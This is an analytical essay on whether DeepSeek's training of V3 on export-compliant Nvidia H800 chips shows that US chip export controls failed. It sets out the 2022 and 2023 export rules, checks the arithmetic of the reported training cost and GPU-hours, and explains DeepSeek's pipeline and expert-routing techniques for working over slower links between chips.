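# DeepSeek's training on Nvidia H800 chips as evidence about export controls

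## The export rules, the H800 chip and the question to be judged

DeepSeek-V3 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market to stay within United States export controls. The controls, introduced in October 2022 and tightened a year later, require a licence to send advanced AI chips to China. V3 and the reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, started an argument over what the controls had achieved. Some people concluded that the controls had failed, others that they had pushed DeepSeek to become efficient, and others that they were still keeping the company short of chips.

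### Why the chips in a cluster exchange data

These chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which perform huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Each multiplication or addition is one FLOP. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run in total FLOP or in GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour). A large model needs more speed and memory than any single chip has. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. At one byte each, they fill 671 gigabytes. An H800 holds 80 gigabytes, so storing the model takes nine chips, and training needs more memory for working data.

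Engineers therefore spread the work over a cluster of chips. In each training step, the chips process a batch of text split into tokens (word fragments), predict what comes next, measure the error and calculate how each parameter should change. Chips that process different text must combine their corrections before the next step, and chips that hold different parts of the model must exchange intermediate results.

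V3 adds to the traffic between chips because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which is divided into many sub-networks (experts) and uses only a few of them to process each token. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's own engineers, describes 256 experts spread over 64 chips. Eight of them process each token, along with one expert that all tokens share. Tokens therefore have to be sent to other chips and the results sent back, in layer after layer.

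NVLink carries data between the eight chips inside one server, and InfiniBand carries it between servers. If either network is too slow, the chips sit idle and utilisation, the share of peak speed that the run achieves, falls. A government that wants to hinder training can therefore restrict either a chip's arithmetic speed or the speed of its links. The first American rule covered only chips that were fast in both respects.

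### The 2022 test and the chip built to pass it

The test appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control office. The office issued it on October 7, and the chip provisions took effect on October 21. A chip needed a licence for China if it met two conditions together:

- a transfer rate to and from other chips of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, added up over all inputs and outputs and in both directions, leaving out ordinary working memory;
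- a processing score of 4,800 or more, where the score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

A chip scores exactly 4,800 if it performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The Bureau would review most licence applications under a presumption of denial, so chips that needed a licence were nearly unavailable to Chinese buyers.

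The H800 was far above the processing limit. Lenovo Press lists the plug-in card version at 1,513 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data. The rule counts speed without this shortcut, which is half as high, about 756 trillion. Multiplying 756 by 16 gives roughly 12,100, two and a half times the limit. DeepSeek used the SXM version, a module mounted inside the server, which scores higher. The H800 fell outside the rule only because it did not meet the rule's other condition. Zhao and colleagues name two differences from the H100, Nvidia's leading chip of the time: the H800's NVLink speed was 400 GB/s instead of 900, and its 64-bit arithmetic was slower.

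| | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip generation | Hopper | Hopper |
| Speed in 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, used for AI | full | same as H100 |
| Processing score, card version (limit 4,800) | about 12,100 | about 12,100 |
| NVLink speed, SXM version (limit 600 GB/s) | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| Speed in 64-bit arithmetic, used for scientific simulation | full | much reduced |
| Licence needed for China, October 2022 rule | yes | no |
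| Licence needed for China, October 2023 rule | yes | yes |

The cut to 64-bit performance matters for simulating physics but hardly at all for training a language model. For an AI company, the H800 was an H100 with slower connections inside the server. InfiniBand, the network between servers, is separate equipment and kept its full speed. People who call the H800 a weak chip have usually missed this, and they tend to see V3 as a triumph over poor hardware when only the connections inside the server were a handicap.

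Sources differ on the H800's link speed. Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800* gave about 300 GB/s at the launch, when Nvidia would not disclose exactly how the chip differed from the H100. DeepSeek's engineers and Lenovo both give 400 GB/s. Some sources give 200 GB/s, which counts the same link in one direction only. Comparing that figure with the H100's 900 GB/s, which counts both directions, makes the H800's link look half as fast as it was.

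*DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains how Nvidia could release a compliant chip so soon. Government sources told CSIS that officials had expected Chinese customers to fall back on the V100, a chip from 2017, and had assumed that Nvidia would need years to produce a new design that passed one half of the test. But Nvidia builds its chips with tiny electrical fuses, so that it can switch off a faulty part after manufacture and still sell the rest. It made the A800 by blowing fuses on the A100, a chip from the generation before Hopper, which lowered the link speed and left the processing speed unchanged. The H800 also required some minor re-engineering.

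### When Nvidia could legally sell the H800

The exact start of the legal window is unclear. Nellis and Lee (2023), in *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*, reported for Reuters on March 21, 2023 that Nvidia had confirmed the chip. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it by then, so the first deliveries came earlier, on a date that Nvidia did not give.

The end of the window is much clearer, although three or four different dates circulate for it. On October 23, 2023, the government told Nvidia that a new licence requirement applied to the H800 immediately, ahead of the rule's official effective date, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported from a company filing. The government had announced the revised rule on October 17, and Nvidia (2023) told investors the same day that the H800 would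 now need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the official text published on October 25, gives November 17 as the effective date, while its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), gives November 16. Counting from the Reuters report, the window lasted seven months, plus any time before March 21.

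CSIS says that A800 and H800 exports were legal for a year. A year is right for the two chips together, since Nvidia began selling the A800 in November 2022, but too long for the H800 alone. Nobody outside Nvidia knows how many of either chip went to China. CSIS puts Nvidia's disclosed sales in China at over $9 billion for the twelve months to October 2023, but that includes chips with little use in AI.

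In the new rule, the Bureau kept the processing limit of 4,800 but dropped the link-speed condition, so a data-centre chip that reached 4,800 now needed a licence however slow its connections were. (In a reply to public comments printed in the same document, the Bureau said it had kept the link-speed measure, but the press release and the new control text both show that it had not.) The Bureau dropped the condition because, it said, some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. It also added a second test, based on processing power relative to chip area, to stop buyers getting round the limit by combining many smaller chips. Washington has changed the rules again since, but these two versions determined the H800's legal status.

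An H800 that reached China in August 2023 could still be running there in late 2024, so its use then is not in itself a sign of smuggling. A judge who treats it as one has confused the date of the training run with the date of the purchase. However, the 2022 rule also restricted less powerful chips if the buyer meant them for a "supercomputer" in China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that the cluster behind V3 was probably large enough to breach that provision. If so, DeepSeek's use of two thousand H800s together may have been unlawful even though the chip itself was lawful as a product. This is IFP's own assessment, based on the likely size of the cluster.

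### DeepSeek, High-Flyer and the reaction to V3 and R1

DeepSeek is a subsidiary of High-Flyer Capital Management, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng co-founded High-Flyer in 2015, founded DeepSeek in 2023 and runs it as chief executive. According to CSIS, the fund was very important to DeepSeek's development. High-frequency trading firms make money by being a few billionths of a second faster than their rivals, so they employ people obsessed with the speed of chips and networks. High-Flyer was also rich and owned a large cluster of A100s before the controls existed. DeepSeek's initial money, hardware and engineering skill therefore did not come from the export rules.

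V3 drew the attention of specialists, and the public reacted when R1 came out on January 20, 2025. Within a week DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion of market value in one day. CSIS considered DeepSeek's models broadly comparable to the best American ones of mid-2024. Yet DeepSeek reported using only 2,048 chips for V3 and spending under $6 million on computing, while the largest companies were building clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

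That contrast does not show that China can do without the chips that export controls restrict, though many commentators in both countries concluded that it did. The controls rest on the idea that strong AI needs a great many chips, and 2,048 downgraded ones seemed to be enough. But that number covers only the final training run, which produced the released model. Earlier experiments and failed attempts also used chips, as does serving the model to users. A company's capabilities depend on its total compute, meaning all the chip capacity it owns or rents for any of these purposes, and a count for one run cannot settle how large that is.

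### Three claims about the same chips

Stated carefully enough to test, the claims are these:

1. The controls failed: they did not keep Chinese companies from training models close to the best American ones.
2. The controls forced efficiency: DeepSeek found its engineering savings because the restrictions left it no easier way.
3. The controls still limited total compute: DeepSeek had less chip capacity than it would have had without them.

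These claims concern different things (a policy's result, the cause of some engineering, a quantity of hardware), so all three could be partly true, though people often argue as if only one could be. Suppose the 2022 rule allowed a chip nearly as good as the one it banned, DeepSeek rewrote its software to cope with the slower links, and from October 2023 it could not legally buy more. In that case the first rule failed at its main task, the slower links prompted some inventions, and the revised rule limited the company's growth. Only an extreme version of the first claim, that the controls made no difference at all, rules out the other two.

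Two of the claims are in tension. CSIS cites reporting by *The Information* that Chinese buyers had effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while the A800 and H800 were on sale, because the legal chips were good enough. The better the H800 was, the worse the 2022 rule looks, but the harder it is to argue that the rule forced DeepSeek to innovate out of desperation. Anyone who makes both claims strongly needs to explain how they fit together.

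Whether the controls failed depends first on what they were for. The Bureau's stated aim in 2022 was to limit China's ability to obtain advanced chips and to develop AI for military and surveillance uses. "Limit" is a lower bar than "prevent". Chinese models keeping level with American ones year after year, or large supplies of banned chips getting through, would be strong evidence of failure. A lasting gap that Chinese developers themselves attribute to hardware would be evidence against it. V3 alone is ambiguous. If DeepSeek trained it on chips bought during the legal window, the natural thing to blame is the threshold the Bureau chose in 2022, and the run is weak evidence about the stricter rule that came after. CSIS takes roughly this view.

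The claim about efficiency needs evidence of cause, which is harder to find. Design choices that make sense only on a chip with slow NVLink would support it, and Zhao and colleagues tie several of theirs to that limit. The claim is weaker where DeepSeek used a technique before the restrictions affected the company, or where laboratories with unrestricted chips arrived at the same technique to save money. CSIS notes that the computing needed for a given level of AI performance had been falling for years, and that DeepSeek's gains fit that trend. High-Flyer's trading background is another rival explanation.

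To judge whether the controls limited DeepSeek's total compute, it helps to know how many chips the company owned, how many it could rent, and what it postponed or gave up for lack of them. Zhao and colleagues designed a network that could in theory connect 16,384 chips, but they deployed just over two thousand because of "policy and regulatory constraints". Liang has also said that the company's problem is the chip bans, not money. These statements deserve some weight, but DeepSeek has reasons to shape the story, since scarcity makes its engineering look better and admitting that it held banned chips would mean admitting to illegal dealing. Large undisclosed holdings, easy rental abroad or good enough Chinese chips would each weaken the claim that the controls limited its compute.

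The first step is therefore to check whether the reported run is arithmetically possible on 2,048 H800s. The next steps are to examine how the engineers coped with slower links, establish which chips DeepSeek used for V3 and its later models, and estimate the company's total holdings with realistic error bars. The last step is to test each of the three claims in turn against the evidence that could weaken it.

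## Checking the reported training run

DeepSeek published enough figures about V3 for outsiders to check them with simple arithmetic. They can calculate how much computation the training required, divide it by the chip time DeepSeek reported, and compare the resulting speed with the H800's peak. A speed above the peak would mean that at least one of the figures is false. A speed just below it would be almost as suspicious, because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data.

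### The reported figures

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) reports that V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and that its training text contained 14.8 trillion tokens. Nearly all the chip time was used for pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text. DeepSeek then trained the model to handle documents of up to 128,000 tokens and finally, in post-training, to answer questions as an assistant.

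| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Days on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | 54.2 |
| Longer context | 119,000 | $238,000 | 2.4 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.1 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 | 56.7 |

DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million by multiplying the run's GPU-hours by an assumed H800 rental price of $2 an hour, rather than by reporting what it paid. At $3 an hour, the same run would cost $8.4 million. GPU-hours are therefore the better figure to debate, and the only one needed for the check.

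The pre-training hours also appear to be calculated rather than measured. DeepSeek gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which for 14.8 trillion tokens comes to exactly the reported 2,664,000. Such a total may leave out time lost to broken hardware and restarts. DeepSeek reports that training was stable and that it never had to return to an earlier version of the model, so the omission is probably small, but the run may have taken somewhat longer than 54 days.

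The dates allow for a training run of about two months. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on its reasoning model, V3's knowledge ends in July 2024. DeepSeek released V3 in December, at least four months later.

### The calculation, step by step

1. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token. To process a token, a chip multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two FLOP. Calculating how the parameters should change takes about four more.
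2. Six times 37 billion parameters times 14.8 trillion tokens is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
3. The 2.664 million GPU-hours of pre-training are 9.6 billion seconds of chip time. Dividing the FLOP by the seconds gives 343 trillion FLOP per second for each chip.
4. The peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is 989 trillion FLOP per second. Nvidia gives this figure for the H100, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, uses it for the H800. Dividing 343 by 989 gives a utilisation of 35%.

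Other companies' runs suggest that 35% is believable. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on H100s. Epoch AI assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training when it estimates the cost of other developers' training runs. V3's result is at the top of Epoch AI's range and a little below Meta's, so it reflects good but not extraordinary engineering.

Two mistakes in this calculation can make the reported run look suspicious when it isn't. The second step should count only the active parameters. Using all 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, and each chip would have had to run at more than six times its 16-bit peak, which makes the run look fraudulent. The other mistake is using the plug-in card's peak of 756 trillion FLOP per second instead of the SXM module's, which raises the calculated utilisation to 45%.

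### Repeating it with DeepSeek's own count

The rule of six FLOP is an approximation that leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to the others in the text. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, so it can't be estimated from the number of parameters alone. Zhao and colleagues include it and estimate 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 222 billion under the rule of six. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip would then have averaged 386 trillion FLOP per second, or 39% of its 16-bit peak.

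The same engineers timed the training of V3 on 2,048 chips and published the results in 2025. They reported 385 trillion FLOP per second per chip and a utilisation of 38.94%, almost exactly matching the calculation from the 2024 figures. They also gave higher figures for the same training, 432 trillion and 43.73%, which count every possible comparison between tokens in attention. Half of these comparisons are unnecessary, because each token may draw only on the tokens before it when a model learns to predict text, and the lower figures exclude them.

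| Way of counting | FLOP per token | Speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six per active parameter | 222 billion | 343 | 35% | 17% |
| With the necessary half of attention | 250 billion | 386 | 39% | 19% |
| With all of attention | about 280 billion | 432 | 44% | 22% |

Combining the two documents gives a further check. According to the 2024 report, DeepSeek processed 15,360 sequences of about 4,000 tokens, or 63 million tokens, in each training step for most of the run. Zhao and colleagues measured 19.9 seconds per step. That works out to 273 billion tokens a day, so 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days.

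All of these numbers come from DeepSeek, so their agreement shows only that the company's account is consistent. That consistency is still some evidence for the account, because if DeepSeek had invented its total in December 2024, it would have had to invent matching step times months later. Outsiders can confirm the parameter counts because DeepSeek published the model, but they cannot confirm the number of tokens or the hours. Epoch AI considers 14.8 trillion tokens reasonable and in line with other models of this size.

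### Which peak to divide by

DeepSeek's engineers ran most of V3's large multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic, which in theory doubles the speed. Nvidia gives the chip a peak 8-bit speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second. Using that peak lowers the utilisation in the first calculation from 35% to 17%, though the chips did the same work in the same time.

The fastest possible speed for V3's training is between the H800's 16-bit and 8-bit peaks, because DeepSeek kept some sensitive parts of the model, including attention, in higher precision. The Interconnects newsletter post *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* likewise puts the gain from partly 8-bit training at less than a factor of two. The 16-bit peak is more useful for comparing V3 with other models, most of which used 16-bit arithmetic, while the 8-bit peak is better for judging how much of the H800's capacity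 DeepSeek left unused.

Epoch AI's own check also used the 8-bit peak, but it assumed plug-in cards, which peak at about 1,500 trillion operations per second. That puts utilisation at about 23%. Epoch AI concluded that DeepSeek's figures were "if anything high" for a model of this design, although many people had doubted them because they seemed too low. DeepSeek's chips were in fact the faster SXM modules, which lowers utilisation to 17% and strengthens Epoch AI's conclusion. In theory, a team that used 8-bit arithmetic more efficiently could have trained V3 in fewer hours.

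Published estimates of 17%, 23%, 35%, 39% and 44% can therefore all describe the same run. A reader needs to know which peak and which FLOP count each percentage uses before using them to compare the efficiency of two laboratories.

### Why Llama 3.1 405B took eleven times as long

V3 is usually compared with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published similar details about that model. Meta's description of it, reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, gives 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. Llama is a dense model, meaning it uses every parameter to process every token. Lockwood reports in *Llama 3.1* that Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens of text and deliberately avoided a mixture-of-experts design.

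| | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 3.1 405B | Llama relative to V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 405 billion | 10.9 times |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.6 trillion | 1.05 times |
| Training FLOP, by the rule of six | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 11.5 times |
| GPU-hours | 2.66 million (pre-training) | 30.84 million | 11.6 times |
| Average speed per chip (trillion FLOP per second) | 343 | 341 | 1.0 times |

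Nearly all of the difference between V3 and Llama comes from the number of active parameters. Meta's slightly longer training text adds 5%, and the speed per chip adds nothing. DeepSeek's own counts, 250 billion FLOP per token for V3 and 2,448 billion for Llama, change the split a little. By those counts, V3 needs about a tenth of Llama's arithmetic, and its chips work 12% faster.

Even that 12% may not be real, because the two companies may have counted chip time differently. Meta describes its figure as the total chip time that training required, which probably includes interruptions, while DeepSeek's looks like chip time per token multiplied by the number of tokens. The two companies report nearly the same speeds, with Meta at 380 to 430 trillion FLOP per second and DeepSeek at 385 to 432 trillion, depending on how one counts attention.

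So DeepSeek got about as much out of each chip as Meta did, not far more than American companies as claimed, at least for this pair of models. That was still an achievement on a chip with slower links, but DeepSeek had help from 8-bit arithmetic, which Meta did not use for Llama, and from software that kept the chips calculating while data was in transit.

The factor of eleven also depends on which model V3 is compared with. Llama 3.1 405B took an exceptional amount of computing to train for an open model of its time. Zhao and colleagues put Qwen-72B, a dense model from the Chinese company Alibaba, at 394 billion FLOP per token, only 1.6 times V3's figure. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3's base model (the version before post-training) was stronger overall than either of them. The mixture-of-experts design therefore did save a great deal of computing, but the factor of eleven compares V3 with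 one particular dense model, not with the American industry.

### What $5.6 million leaves out

The best-known mistake about V3 is to read $5.6 million as the cost of developing the model, or even of building the company. DeepSeek warned in its report that the total excludes "costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a model and retrain it to find out what that part contributes.

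One example gives an idea of how much chip time DeepSeek's experiments took. Before using 8-bit arithmetic for V3, DeepSeek tested it on two smaller models, training each on about a trillion tokens and comparing the results with 16-bit training. The larger model resembled DeepSeek-V2, the company's previous model, which needs 155 billion FLOP per token. Training it once in each format would take roughly 220,000 GPU-hours at V3's speed, nearly twice the chip time that DeepSeek lists for everything after V3's pre-training.

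The 5,000 hours of post-training are also incomplete because V3's total leaves out the cost of making a model in the R1 series. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by training it on that model's output.

Epoch AI found that final training runs took a minority of the research computing at each of three other developers, OpenAI and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. The share at DeepSeek is unknown, so nobody can calculate its development budget by multiplying $5.6 million by a standard factor.

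A company's costs also include salaries and the computing that serves its users. Epoch AI separates these in its breakdown of AI companies' spending. Press reports of Anthropic's projections implied total expenses of about $9.7 billion in 2025 and put the cost of training its models at $4.1 billion. Comparing V3's $5.6 million with either figure sets one training run against a year of spending. The comparison also leaves out what DeepSeek paid for its servers, which is part of the question of how many chips it held.

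A fair comparison uses the same price per GPU-hour for both final training runs. At $2 an hour, Llama 3.1 405B's would cost about $62 million, or about eleven times DeepSeek's figure. That gap is still large, but much smaller than the factors of hundreds or thousands that careless comparisons produce.

### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek gave no training cost when it released R1. In September 2025, it reported a cost of $294,000 in the version of the paper that *Nature* published, again assuming $2 per GPU-hour. The details are in the supplement.

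*DeepSeek-R1* describes 64 servers with eight H800s each, or 512 chips. DeepSeek ran them for about 198 hours (101,000 GPU-hours) to train R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner, by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and receives rewards for good ones. It then ran the same chips for about 80 hours (41,000 GPU-hours) to train R1 itself. Creating example data for R1 took another 5,000 GPU-hours, bringing the total to 147,000. R1's own run accounts for only $82,000 of the cost.

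The multiplication is correct, but the test that worked for V3 is of little use for R1. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write enormous numbers of answers before it can learn from them, and Zhao and colleagues call the speed at which it writes them a critical bottleneck. A reader therefore can't infer much about the hours from the number of parameters and training tokens, and has to rely on DeepSeek's word much more than for V3.

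The $294,000 for R1 comes on top of the cost of V3's base model, which DeepSeek trained further to make R1, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out. The base model is by far the largest omission, since R1 accounts for 5% of the combined cost of about $5.9 million. The $294,000 also leaves out the cost of preparatory experiments with a 30-billion-parameter model, which DeepSeek ran on older A100 chips, and of the people who checked the example data.

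Some press coverage missed this. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* opened by comparing the $294,000 with a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that building a new model could one day cost $100 billion. CTV News compared it with a 2023 remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that training foundation models had cost much more than $100 million. A foundation model is the large general model that a company trains first and then refines. Altman's figure should therefore be compared with V3's $5.6 million, though it is unclear whether he was also counting experiments.

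DeepSeek assigned 512 chips to one stage of the work, a quarter as many as it used for V3. It would be a similar error to infer from this how many chips it owned.

### How much the check can settle

The reported run is plausible. Nothing in the arithmetic requires hidden chips, a secret technique or a speed that other laboratories have not reached.

The test is much better at catching a figure that is too low than at confirming the exact one. If DeepSeek had claimed half as many GPU-hours, each chip would have needed to reach 69% to 78% of its 16-bit peak, far above what Meta managed, and doubt would be reasonable. But if DeepSeek really used twice as many hours as it reported, the true utilisation would be 17% to 20%, which is within the range that Epoch AI assumes for ordinary runs, so the calculation could not expose the understatement. The matching step times make such an understatement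 less likely. So does the fact that DeepSeek published some of the software it used, which lets other engineers measure how fast that software runs.

The arithmetic also shows little about which chips DeepSeek used or how many. It rules out the A100, whose 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second is below the speed the run required. But an H100 calculates as fast as an H800, so the same GPU-hours on H100s would also pass the test. Similarly, 2.664 million GPU-hours could be 2,048 chips running for 54 days or 4,096 chips running for 27. The calculation assumes that DeepSeek reported both the type and the number of chips correctly.

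Even if the reported training run is accurate, it doesn't show how many other chips DeepSeek had. The company could have trained V3 exactly as it reported while running ten thousand other chips, or while having almost no others.

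## How DeepSeek trained over slower links between chips

During training, DeepSeek's H800s worked about as fast as Meta's H100s, although NVLink, the connection between chips inside each server, ran at less than half its speed on the H100. This was possible only because the chips rarely had to wait for data. Some of the techniques that reduced waiting dealt with the slower NVLink, and others dealt with limits that H100 clusters also have. To tell them apart, we can ask whether an engineer with H100s would also have wanted each technique.

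### Why moving data took as long as computing

V3 represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, which 61 layers update in turn. In all but the first three layers, eight of 256 experts process the token, and the 256 experts are spread across 64 chips in eight servers. A step called dispatch sends the list to the eight experts, and a step called combine collects their results and adds them up.

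The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1, so chips that alternated between the two would sit idle about half the time. The University of Washington's *Introducing Piper* (2026), which presents a system for scheduling such work, links the ratio to the slow connections between servers.

The NVLink connections inside a server are three to four times faster than the InfiniBand connections between servers. NVLink has a nominal speed of 200 GB/s in each direction and reaches about 160 GB/s in practice. Each chip also has its own InfiniBand adapter with a nominal speed of 50 GB/s, or about 40 GB/s after Zhao and colleagues allow for delays and small messages. The published specifications list both networks at 400, but NVLink's figure is in gigabytes per second and counts both directions, while InfiniBand's is in gigabits per second (eight bits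 to a byte) and counts one.

Even after Nvidia cut NVLink's speed, InfiniBand was still the slower link. Zhao and colleagues write that each server had eight 400-gigabit adapters to compensate for the weaker NVLink. But *K2-V2* (2025), the report on a model trained on H200s with full-speed NVLink, lists the same eight adapters per server. DeepSeek's network between servers was therefore normal for a good Hopper cluster rather than a special remedy for slower NVLink.

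### Doing without tensor parallelism

Tensor parallelism, a common way to fit a large model onto many chips, divides each big multiplication among several chips, which then have to add up their partial results before the next calculation can start. This happens in every layer and moves a lot of data, so engineers usually keep these chips inside one server, where NVLink connects them. At 400 GB/s instead of 900 GB/s, each exchange takes 2.25 times as long.

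Zhao and colleagues say they avoided tensor parallelism when training V3 because NVLink speed was limited. They still used it selectively when serving the model, because it shortens the wait for an answer. The decision to avoid it in training is more directly connected to the export rules than any other choice in V3's design.

The evidence is mixed on whether slower links led DeepSeek to train without tensor parallelism. The 2024 report calls the technique "costly" and says DeepSeek could do without it because its engineers had saved so much memory elsewhere. They recalculated some intermediate results instead of storing them, kept a running average of the parameters in the servers' ordinary memory, and stored part of the training records in 16 bits instead of 32. K2-V2, which was trained with full-speed NVLink, did use tensor parallelism. But the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes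 another mixture-of-experts model trained without it, so the choice is not unique to DeepSeek.

### Pipeline parallelism and the DualPipe schedule

DeepSeek divided the model by layers, using 16-way pipeline parallelism. Each of 16 groups of chips held about four consecutive layers and passed its output to the next group. With 2,048 chips in total, each group had 128, enough to hold two copies of a layer's experts, since each copy was spread across 64 chips.

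An assembly line has idle stations when it starts up and when it empties. Training makes this worse because each batch goes through the line twice, first in a forward pass, where the model makes its predictions, and then in a backward pass, where the error travels from the last layer to the first. Engineers split each batch into micro-batches to keep more stations busy, but some idle time (the "bubble") remains. The usual schedule is called 1F1B because each station alternates one forward and one backward pass.

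DeepSeek's *DualPipe*, the published code for V3's schedule, gives formulas for the idle time per step. They use these symbols:

- PP is the number of pipeline stages, 16 for V3.
- F is the time one stage needs for the forward pass of one micro-batch.
- B is the time it needs for the whole backward pass.
- W is the part of B that calculates the changes to the stage's own parameters.
- F&B is the time for one forward and one backward pass that run together.

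The third column below assumes that F and W each take one unit of time, B takes two, and F&B takes three because running two passes together saves no time.

| Schedule | Idle time | Units of time with 16 stages | Copies of the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | (PP − 1) × (F + B) | 45 | 1 |
| ZB1P | (PP − 1) × (F + B − 2W) | 15 | 1 |
| DualPipe | (PP/2 − 1) × (F&B + B − 3W) | 14 | 2 |

On these assumptions, DualPipe cuts idle time by more than two thirds compared with 1F1B, but it is hardly better than ZB1P, an earlier schedule. Sea AI Lab's *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* explains where the gain comes from. The previous stage needs only one half of the backward pass, the error signal. The other half, W, concerns only the current stage's parameters, so a chip can postpone it and use it to fill a gap. DeepSeek adopted this idea and credited it, so most of the gain over 1F1B comes from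 earlier work by others.

DualPipe adds a way to overlap communication with computation. The engineers split each pass into attention, dispatch, expert computation and combine. They paired a forward pass with the backward pass of a different micro-batch, so that one computes while the other's data is on the network. DualPipe feeds micro-batches into the pipeline from both ends so that forward and backward passes are available at the same time. Running the two together takes less time than running them one after the other, and idle time falls below the 14 units in the table.

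Feeding data in from both ends requires two copies of the model's parameters, because the first group of chips has to hold the last layers as well as the first, the second group the second-last layers as well as the second, and so on. The chips had room for both copies because DeepSeek had spread the experts, which make up most of the model, over so many of them. A later analysis, *DualPipe could be better without the Dual*, describes a schedule that avoids the second copy but doubles the traffic between pipeline stages.

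In the timings that Zhao and colleagues published, the chips spent about 14 of the 19.9 seconds in a training step on paired forward and backward passes. According to DeepSeek, all the traffic in these passes can take place during computation. Another 3.6 seconds went to unpaired passes, and the chips were idle for 2.1 seconds, about a tenth of the step, because of the pipeline. That is respectable, but short of the perfect efficiency that some accounts of DualPipe suggest.

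DualPipe mostly hides communication delays caused by InfiniBand, so it would be useful even if NVLink were faster. DeepSeek notes that the schedule also has advantages when communication is light.

### Sending each token to at most four servers

DeepSeek also reduced the traffic it had to hide by limiting each token to experts in no more than four servers. If a token's eight experts are in eight different servers, the token has to cross InfiniBand eight times. If two of them share a server, one crossing is enough for both, because the receiving server can pass the token on over NVLink.

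Each expert has a score for how well it matches the token. The software first adds up the two highest scores among the 32 experts on each server and keeps the four servers with the highest sums. It then picks the token's eight experts from the 128 on those servers. The sending chip transmits one copy of the token to each of these servers over InfiniBand, always to the chip in the same position (chip three to chip three, for example), and that chip forwards it over NVLink to the chips with the chosen experts. On the way back, each server adds up its experts' results and returns only the sum.

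A single token shows the effect. DeepSeek dispatched tokens as 8-bit numbers, so the 7,168 numbers take 7,168 bytes, apart from some small scaling factors. The results come back as 16-bit numbers, which take twice the space. At 50 GB/s, one token in one layer requires the following, where µs means a millionth of a second:

| InfiniBand traffic for one token | Eight servers | Four servers |
|---|---|---|
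| Dispatch, 8-bit | 57,344 bytes, 1.15 µs | 28,672 bytes, 0.57 µs |
| Combine, 16-bit | 114,688 bytes, 2.29 µs | 57,344 bytes, 1.15 µs |
| Round trip | 172,032 bytes, 3.44 µs | 86,016 bytes, 1.72 µs |

Zhao and colleagues compare the worst cases, where the limit halves the traffic. The average saving is smaller. Eight experts picked at random from 256 would be in about 5.3 different servers, not eight, so a limit of four saves roughly a quarter to a third. The table also leaves out the possibility that one of the servers may be the token's own, and that copy needs no InfiniBand.

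In each training step, a chip handles about 490,000 tokens in each of three or four layers with experts, and every token makes the round trip once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. These transfers take about 6 seconds per step over InfiniBand if each token goes to four servers, and about 12 seconds if it goes to eight. If the chips had stopped computing for those 6 seconds in every step, V3's pre-training would have taken about 71 days instead of 54.

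Six seconds is much less than the reported 1:1 ratio implies. Sending eight copies with 16-bit numbers in both directions would take about 16 seconds, close to the time the chips spent working in each step. The ratio may therefore describe the problem before DeepSeek reduced the traffic, though this is only an inference from the published figures.

#### Why 3.2 experts per server take no extra time

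InfiniBand, at 50 GB/s, delivers one copy of a token in 0.14 µs. NVLink runs at 160 GB/s, so it can forward 3.2 copies in the same time. A token can therefore use an average of 3.2 experts per server before NVLink becomes the slower of the two. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* points out that across four servers, a token could use about 13 experts in the same communication time as eight.

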